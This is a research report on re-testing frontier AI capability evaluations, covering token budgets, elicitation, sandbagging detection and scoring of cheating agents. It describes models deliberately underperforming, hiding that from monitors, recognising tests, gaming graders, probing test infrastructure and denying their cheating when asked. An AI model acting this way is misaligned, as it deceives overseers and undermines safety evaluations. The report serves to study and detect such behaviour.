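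This creates a difficulty for re-tests, because an evaluator who reads the first test's transcripts sees the tasks that will produce the final score. One solution is to divide the work. Some staff read those transcripts and repair only faults that would affect any agent, such as a broken scoring script. Others build the new agent using different tasks and do not see the original ones until the agent is finished.

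### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or another month of training, so the two sides need to agree on how much effort is enough, preferably before the work begins.

One approach is to match the resources of a realistic attacker. UK AISI considers different attackers' elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For a threshold about small criminal groups, the evaluator might allow two experienced engineers six weeks and $100,000 of computing, with no access to the weights. If the model stays below the cut-off, the finding holds for attackers of that kind. This approach keeps the cost predictable and lets outsiders check whether the evaluator did what it promised, but it depends on a guess about the attackers.

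The alternative is to seek the model's maximum capability. This suits thresholds that concern well-funded states or a model acting on its own, as well as open-weight releases, which the developer cannot take back. Seeking the maximum costs more and has no clear stopping point.

Evaluators look for a plateau, where further work no longer raises the score on the development tasks. A plateau can be misleading if all the attempts are alike. Glazunov and Brand expected Meta's original prompt to level off at around 0.50 on buffer overflows however often they repeated it, because it produced only partial solutions, but their own agent scored 1.00. There is better evidence that little remains to be gained when several quite different methods all fail, as in OpenAI's hacking tests.

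Even then, METR recommends a safety margin for improvements that a developer or an attacker might make later. Suppose a re-test ends at 38% against a cut-off of 50%. A further gain of 8 points, like the one METR got from improving its agent, would leave the model below the cut-off, but a gain of 15 would put it above.

The evaluator can stop early if the model crosses the cut-off on tasks not used for tuning. Otherwise, the evaluator should use all of the agreed effort and publish how the score on the development tasks changed over time. If that score was still rising in the last week, the evaluator ran out of time before it levelled off, and the final score is weaker support for the developer's finding.

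## Setting the compute budget

Evaluators limit how much computation an agent may use on each task, and even a well-built agent can fail if this limit stops it too early. They usually set this compute budget in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, though some limit steps, time or money instead. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and those tokens count too, so a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens even if the agent writes far fewer.

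### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can use extra tokens serially, in one longer attempt, or in parallel, in several separate attempts. In a longer attempt it can explore, notice a mistake and try something else. Separate attempts help when an agent tends to commit early to a bad approach, but each needs enough tokens to make progress.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI estimated how models would do if the same total number of tokens went to one long attempt or to ten shorter ones. They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to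 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the rate rose only from about 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems, so small differences mean little.

The best split between more attempts and longer ones depends on the task. For short questions, many attempts work well, but an attack with dozens of dependent steps needs at least one attempt long enough to complete it.

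### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compared the number of tokens agents need to complete a task with the time a skilled person needs. It covered 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. The number of tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. Wasteful attempts don't explain this pattern, because for each task AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens, across all agents.

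As a rule of thumb, AISI suggests thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These figures are rough, because they rise faster than the fitted power law implies. Estimates of how long a task takes a human are also uncertain. AISI first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network, and later revised this to about 20.

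A fixed token cap affects long tasks most, because they may need more tokens than it allows. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish the attack with a larger budget.

### How to read a capability curve

A capability curve shows how a model's success rate changes with its compute budget. To draw one, an evaluator lets each attempt run up to a high token limit and records how many tokens the agent has used if it succeeds. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that succeeded within that budget. Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor.

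If the curve is still rising where the test stopped, the final score is a lower bound, because a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. If it has levelled off, more tokens are unlikely to help that agent much, though a better scaffold still might. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

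Estimating an agent's performance on a small budget from the early part of a longer attempt saves money, but METR (2026) points out that the estimate can be misleading. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. A re-tester should therefore run at least some separate attempts at the developer's original cap.

### What larger budgets revealed

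In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their own private hacking tasks. They compared models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that the newer models kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

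In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to measure success rates precisely.

Longer attacks gave a similar result. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% appears to be a relative gain, because Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps on one network, "The Last Ones", at 10 million tokens, and adding 59% gives 15.6, close to the 16 AISI has reported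 for it at 100 million. The extra steps required no technical skill from the person running the model, so an amateur attacker could get them by paying for more tokens.

AISI's July study measured the effect of the token budget on time horizons, defined here as the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because the longest task in this set takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. But the estimate for one model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

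AISI concludes that newer models benefit more from extra compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. The two findings are compatible if newer models gain at about the same rate but keep improving at larger budgets.

### Where extra compute adds little

On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, raising the token limit from 16,000 to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. Letting the models submit several answers and counting the best one raised scores, but models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A user who couldn't tell which answer was best would not get that benefit.

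Software tests also gave smaller gains at the largest budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the budget from about 16 to 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. In its July study, AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 and 10 million tokens, so most of the improvement seems to come at budgets below the largest in common use.

Weaker models may level off because they can't do the remaining tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on "The Last Ones" within the tested budget. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When the time allowed was extended by up to 32 times, several smaller open models solved more tasks but still levelled off below the stronger models.

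The same experiment shows how a time limit can make a good scaffold look bad. More than half of the failures under the standard limits were timeouts. With GPT-5.4, one scaffold initially scored about 20 percentage points higher than another, but most of that gap disappeared with more time, because the slower scaffold could solve many of the same tasks but needed longer to finish them.

Longer attempts can make performance worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. The growing record of earlier steps interfered with the agents' reasoning, and they failed some tasks with a larger budget that they had solved with a smaller one. A capability curve can't show this decline if it counts a task as solved whenever the agent succeeds at any point. If a task requires one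 final answer, the evaluator should score that answer too.

Extra compute seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether an exploit gets into the target. The agent can then discard a bad attempt and use its remaining tokens on a different one. Without such a check, it may stop at a wrong answer or abandon a right one. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by telling models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 without it.

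In a re-test, the agent should get only the feedback a real user would have. Larger budgets may matter less in disputes over biology than over hacking, because laboratory plans are slow to check. However, these studies did not test dangerous biology tasks.

### Choosing a budget large enough to be informative

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets beyond which more compute no longer extends the range of tasks a model can solve. Below that budget, a model may fail only because the test ended too soon. The right budget depends on both the model and the tasks, so one that was ample for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

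If the curve never levels off, the evaluator has to decide how much spending is relevant to the threshold. In his 2026 ICML talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes that safety frameworks account for "realistic high-compute use". For a threshold about criminals, that could mean the most a criminal group would plausibly pay.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On one of its challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224 on average, which many attackers could afford. The measure is less useful when one failed attempt would alert the target and end the attack.

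Cost per success can also help set the cap. It is high with a very small budget, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as hopeless attempts use up more tokens. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget where it is lowest. That suits an attacker trying to save money, but it can miss the hardest tasks, which a model may solve only after the average cost has started to rise. A re-test meant to find the limit of a model's ability should use a larger budget.

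### A worked example

Suppose a developer sets its cybersecurity threshold at a 50% success rate on 60 hard hacking tasks. The developer runs the model five times on each task, stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and measures a 35% success rate. It reports that the model is below the threshold, and critics object that the token limit was too low.

The re-tester first makes one attempt per task at 2.5 million tokens, to check that it can roughly reproduce the 35%. It then makes five attempts per task with a limit of 50 million tokens, using software that summarizes the agent's earlier work so that it fits in its context window. It also raises the limits on time and steps, so that only the token limit can end an attempt early.

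AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85. At that rate, excluding staff time, the 60 short attempts cost at most about $130 and the 300 long ones at most $12,750. The actual cost should be lower because successful attempts end early. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit averaged around $10, which would bring the 300 long attempts to about $3,000. Newer models may cost more, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

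The table shows three results the re-tester might get.

| Tokens per attempt | Fast rise | Levels off | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 million | 39% | 39% | 37% |
| 10 million | 43% | 41% | 39% |
| 25 million | 48% | 42% | 42% |
| 50 million | 52% | 42% | 44% |

With the fast rise, the model passes 50% at about 34 million tokens, or $29 per attempt. But with only 60 tasks, a score of 52% is too close to the cut-off to be conclusive. The re-tester could let the 144 unsuccessful attempts continue to 100 million tokens, which would add at most $6,100. If the trend holds, the score will reach about 56%.

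If the curve levels off at 42%, the re-tester can stop. The 174 remaining attempts will have continued from 25 million to 50 million tokens without success, so doubling the budget again would probably add little. The objection to the developer's token cap then doesn't overturn its finding, though critics could still argue that the agent was weak.

The slow rise is the hardest case. At two percentage points per doubling, the model would reach 50% at about 460 million tokens, or $390 per attempt. The trend might not continue that far, but many criminals could afford $390. The re-tester should therefore try some of the unsolved tasks with a much larger budget before supporting the finding. Ten attempts of 500 million tokens would cost up to $4,250. If they all fail, the re-tester should report the amount spent because, as Irregular points out, a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very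 different from one abandoned after $2.

If the threshold concerns complete attacks, the re-tester should add a simulated network. Ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, would cost about $850, and the 60 attempts in the earlier sample access request would cost about $5,100. Ten attempts can be enough to find a rare success. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones" with that limit, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

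The re-tester can save money by repeating tasks less where the result is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, the tool avoided 57% to 97% of planned runs, though a re-test with only five attempts per task has fewer runs to cut. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

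Ending individual attempts early is riskier. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping an agent as soon as it predicted that it would fail saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The re-tester could accept that loss while developing the agent, but not in the scored runs, because the larger budget is there to allow late successes.

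### Why a low cap is still useful

AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track hacking ability over time. Giving every model the same small budget makes the results comparable and keeps the tasks from becoming too easy. AISI found that without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate their time horizons. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time.

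A low token cap can also show fairly accurately which models are roughly equal. AISI compared open models with older closed ones and found the same matches at 2.5 million tokens as at 50 million. But such a comparison doesn't show how close any model is to a danger threshold.

The cap can also hide differences between generations, which matters when a developer relies on comparing a new model with an older one. If both models stop at 2.5 million tokens, they may look equally capable even though the new model would keep improving with a larger budget and the old one would not. The developer should also compare them at high budgets.

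## Checking whether the model held back

A larger budget won't help if the model is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Before supporting a low score, a re-tester has to work out whether the model failed because of inability, poor elicitation, refusal or sandbagging.

### Telling the causes apart

A model that lacks a skill will fail however the evaluator asks. A model that has the skill can still fail if elicitation is poor, meaning that the prompts, tools or budget don't bring the skill out. A model may also refuse, openly declining all or part of the task, or sandbag, appearing to try but doing worse than it could.

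*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well across the task. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the skill itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a test of translating French words. The capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works, whether or not anything is hiding it on purpose.

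| Causes to separate | What to check |
|---|---|
| Inability or poor elicitation | Does a better prompt, tool or budget raise the score? |
| Inability or refusal | Does a safeguards-off version score higher? |
| Inability or sandbagging | Does training on a few correct examples, too few to teach the skill, produce a high score? |
| Poor elicitation or refusal | Do the transcripts show failed attempts or declined requests? |
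| Refusal or sandbagging | Does the score stay far below the model's known ability after it stops refusing? |
| Poor elicitation or sandbagging | Does the score change with what the model believes will follow from it, while the task and tools stay the same? |

The last pair is the hardest to separate, because better elicitation can raise the score in both cases. Refusal is much easier to identify if the evaluator has the right access. METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

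Sandbagging can come from the model or its developer. For example, a model might underperform to avoid losing an ability, or a developer might train a model to do badly on tests, much as Volkswagen used software to hide its cars' high emissions from inspectors.

Sometimes a model holds back without anyone intending it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer may try to remove a dangerous ability but only hide it. Training a model not to refuse could also stop the open refusals but leave the model quietly underperforming.

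The model's answers may look the same in all these cases, so the evaluator also needs the developer's records. Training data that rewards wrong answers on test-like tasks would suggest that the developer is the source of the low score. If the data contains no such rewards and the model's reasoning mentions the consequences of a high score, the model is the more likely source. Testing earlier checkpoints can show at which stage of training the score fell.

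### Test models with a hidden ability

Researchers can test detection methods on models with a known hidden ability, the kind of check that Redwood Research recommends for elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for this purpose. Each model performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. The researchers therefore knew the ability was still there when they tried to recover it without the password.

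Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability on tasks that required long written answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered hidden ability in the others.

When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained well below its own best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this as a weakness in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

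They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later showed that models can be trained to resist this kind of elicitation.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, used a tougher lock that also altered the model's internal representations. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still recover the hidden ability, but steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs, could not.

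### AISI's auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers already knew which models had a hidden ability. The UK AI Security Institute, working with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a more realistic experiment in December 2025. A red team of three or four people built five models, and a blue team of similar size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking, hard science questions and tic-tac-toe.

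The blue team didn't know how the red team had trained the models. It could compare each one only with a small model it knew to be honest. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every honest model, and back up each accusation with clear evidence. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase and 80 in the second, and could train the models only in the second.

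This table shows the blue team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but fond of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest: a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

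The blue team judged only one of the five models correctly in phase one, and two in phase two. At first it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules rewarded confidence.

The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round. It caught one of two sandbaggers and moderately suspected the other, without accusing any honest model. The sandbaggers in that round were cruder, and the honest models had no odd behaviors to confuse the team.

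### The ten methods and their false alarms

The researchers examined ten detection methods during the game and the analysis that followed. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

| Method | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looked for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models |
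| Prompting | Tried many prompts and looked for unusual gains | Some honest models gained more than Cedar |
| User personas | Had the model write the prompts it expected, in case it gave itself away | Did not separate sandbaggers from honest models |
| Deception probes | Used simple classifiers to look for dishonesty in the model's activations | Picked out Cedar, but double negatives also set them off |
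| Sandbagging probes* | Trained similar classifiers on deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes, and missed Oak |
| Fuzzing* | Added noise to the weights and looked for a higher score | Scores often rose even when the model wasn't sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Broke activations into features that people can interpret | Found suspicious features, but might also have raised false alarms |
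| Training on the same test | Trained the model on one correct demonstration | Recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers, but also raised some honest models' scores |
| Training on a different test | Checked whether gains carried over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Anti-refusal training | Trained the model to answer harmful requests | Did not raise the sandbaggers' scores |

Expectations can mislead an evaluator. Yew was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. Automated transcript analysis also wrongly flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%.

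Training on the same test was the most effective method, but it also caused false alarms. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 percentage points. Most models approached a perfect score on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves. The blue team also kept the training stage with the largest gain on the test, which would tend to exaggerate small improvements.

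The blue team failed to detect Oak in phase two because they ran out of time to train it on hacking puzzles. Researchers later found that one demonstration raised its score on these puzzles by about 35 points. But the password raised it by only 13 points, so the demonstration probably did more than remove the sandbagging. A large gain therefore doesn't show exactly how much ability a model was hiding.

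Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether any is present. This is sensible for a capability threshold, because a hidden ability is dangerous whether or not the model is hiding it deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters, because sandbagging could signal other deceptive behavior.

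The recommendation is harder to follow with a frontier model. The blue team's demonstrations came from a stronger model, but a developer testing the most capable model has no stronger one to generate them. Human experts can write demonstrations for some tasks, but not for abilities beyond their own. Demonstrations in another model's style can also disrupt the tested model's usual way of reasoning.

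Both sandbaggers were versions of the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part, so the game can't establish how often each method succeeds. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to.

### What later work changed

Research suggests that evaluators with access to a model's internals can recover hidden ability without retraining the model. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied 48 sandbagging versions of three small models. They proposed that early layers record the decision to sandbag along one direction in the model's activations, and that a later layer uses this record when choosing an answer. They intervened between those layers, replacing the recorded value with the one the model has when it answers honestly.

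This edit restored the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs on three kinds of lock. The median run recovered 96% of the gap between the sandbagging and honest scores. The edit failed at every layer on a fourth kind, similar to the one in *The Elicitation Game*. Tan and colleagues unlocked those models by replaying the internal record that a password had left.

An evaluator may not be able to use either technique on an unfamiliar model, because the first requires examples of the model answering honestly and the second was built around a known password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it. This recovers part of the hidden ability and gives researchers a rough picture of honest behavior for comparison.

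Another check comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. A person who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score about as well as someone guessing. Anyone who does much worse must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right and has about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer.

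But a model can hold back and still get a normal score. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, could also pass this check.

The main setback in 2026 was evidence that models' written reasoning may not reveal sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues had hoped that real sandbaggers would be easier to catch than their test models, because a real sandbagger might have to reason about when and how to underperform. Astra makes that less likely. OpenAI reports that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. Astra can also complete more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and is better at controlling what it writes.

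### Do released models sandbag without instructions?

Evidence of uninstructed sandbagging is limited. UK AISI found that models released up to October 2025 could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence that they tried it spontaneously. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no instances.

Models have sandbagged when a test gave them a reason to. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved. These results are evidence that the model can recognize when a low score would serve a goal, but not that it would have such a goal in an ordinary capability test.

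*Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists one apparent case of sandbagging, so we can't say that nobody has seen it in a frontier model. But nothing in these reports suggests that sandbagging is common, and poor elicitation remains the more likely explanation for most low scores.

The reassuring reports have a weakness, though. Monitoring finds only the sandbagging that a model reveals in its words or actions, and Cedar passed a long search of its transcripts. A finding of no sandbagging is much stronger evidence if the same monitors have, in a blind test, caught models that were secretly sandbagging.

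### When the model knows it is a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if something distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, could provide that distinction.

Apollo measured how often Astra mentioned this in its reasoning during tests for deception and sabotage. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At Astra's maximum setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for the tests. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

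How often a model shows awareness of being tested depends heavily on the situation. When OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The simulation may have been easier to recognize as a test, but the comparison is rough because a mix of models did the original work.

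*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 3,000 outputs from each of six open models. For every model, at least 93.9% of outputs showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and no more than 0.2% showed explicit awareness. These figures count only awareness that a model puts into words, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, warn that when a new model mentions tests less often, evaluators can't tell whether it notices them less or has just stopped saying so. They trained an open model to leave any recognition of a test out of its reasoning but to add a marker to its final answer whenever it recognized one. Researchers can use the marker to check whether methods that examine a model's internals detect awareness the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

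A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is sandbagging. GPT-5.5 often suspected a test but still answered correctly. To sandbag, a model needs a reason to underperform as well as the knowledge that it is in a test. Awareness does make a clean result less informative, because a model that behaves well in a test it recognizes may not behave well when it thinks the situation is real.

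A re-tester can compare the model's scores on runs where it mentions being tested with its scores on runs where it doesn't. OpenAI did something similar with misbehavior in its coding simulation. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behavior, but awareness it didn't mention still could.

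### Does a new evaluator help?

A new evaluator has no reason to protect the developer's finding. It can use unfamiliar tasks, which may get around a lock that the developer tied to its own tests. But the model is the same, so any motive it has to underperform will remain.

A second low score from a separate team normally supports the first, but it adds almost nothing if the model recognizes both tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

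An outsider may even be in a worse position than the developer. The most effective method in AISI's game was training the model, and AISI notes that outside testers don't always have the access to do this. A government institute that can only send prompts could easily miss sandbagging that the developer would catch. If the developer won't let outsiders train the model, its own staff could do the training while the institute chooses the examples, watches the process and scores the trained model on tasks the developer hasn't seen.

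The institute can also use the harmless tasks that test for damage from removing refusals to help confirm that it received the right model. These tasks might reveal a substitution, but they can't rule out one that changes only how the model performs on dangerous tasks.

### A checklist for the re-test

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't rule out |
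|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the transcripts and raw reasoning | Whether the model openly refused, had broken tools or wrote down a plan to fail | A plan that the model never wrote down |
| 2. Run a safeguards-off version | Whether refusals explain the low score | Sandbagging, or damage done by removing the refusals |
| 3. Look for strange score patterns | That the model knows answers it avoids, if it scores far below chance | A careful imitation of a weaker model |
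| 4. Change the apparent purpose and consequences of the test | That inability isn't the whole explanation, if the score rises clearly on the same tasks | Sandbagging by a model that recognizes every version as a test |
| 5. Train on a few correct examples, then score other tasks | That the model can do much better, if its score rises sharply | Abilities nobody can demonstrate, or a model that resists training |
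| 6. Examine the model's internals | Supporting evidence of deception or hidden ability | False alarms, or sandbagging that leaves no familiar trace |
| 7. Repeat the checks on honest models and known sandbaggers | How often the checks miss sandbagging or raise false alarms | Natural sandbagging that differs from the trained kind |

Suppose a model solves 20% of 100 hacking tasks, and the cut-off is 30%. A version without safeguards solves 22%, so refusals explain little of the low score. The re-tester then trains that version on one correct solution to a separate task, and its score on the original 100 rises to 45%. The same training raises the score of a comparison model that does not hold back from 20% to 28%.

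The below-threshold finding no longer holds, because the model can clear the cut-off with very little help. Its gain of 23 points, against 8 for the honest model, suggests that it had hidden ability, but Baobab and Yew are reasons not to accuse it of sandbagging on that evidence alone. The re-tester should next change the apparent stakes, study the model's reasoning and ask for the training records. Repairing the hacking test may be enough if these checks suggest poor elicitation, but if they suggest sandbagging, the model's low scores in biology and AI research should be rechecked too.

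## Scoring the runs and weighing two results that disagree

A re-tester who finds a dangerous ability has to check that the agent didn't cheat before challenging the developer's finding.

### How agents cheat

CAISI staff used an AI tool to search the center's old test transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman sort the cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets the answer from elsewhere, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. For example, CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit known software flaws, but some agents instead crashed the target server with a denial-of-service attack. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the transcripts from that test, compared with 0.3% on Cybench, another set of hacking tasks.

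In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. In the tests, agents had to find a hidden string by attacking a simulated system, and nobody prompted them to cheat. AISI counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. An AI monitor read the full record of each run but may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter a lot.

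The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the test software for answers. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their reasoning wasn't enough to catch the cheating either, because they often didn't mention it there. A few considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

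An attempt to cheat raises the score only if it works. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for all the capability results they publish, and to their knowledge, none of those results counts a success achieved by cheating. A re-tester needs to allow time to do the same.

### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes a result remains unusable even after careful reading. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI provided access to the model and its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its Codex software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published summary. The two organizations informally understood that this review would cover only confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right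 to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the test as formal oversight.

METR wanted to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it added code to its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

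The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding cheated successes had halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. For Sol, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest.

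None of the three treatments is neutral. Counting the runs as failures assumes Sol couldn't have done the tasks honestly, which may be too harsh on a model clever enough to find the shortcut. Dropping them assumes Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting them as successes credits Sol with a different skill from the one being tested, though that skill may be relevant if the dispute is about hacking.

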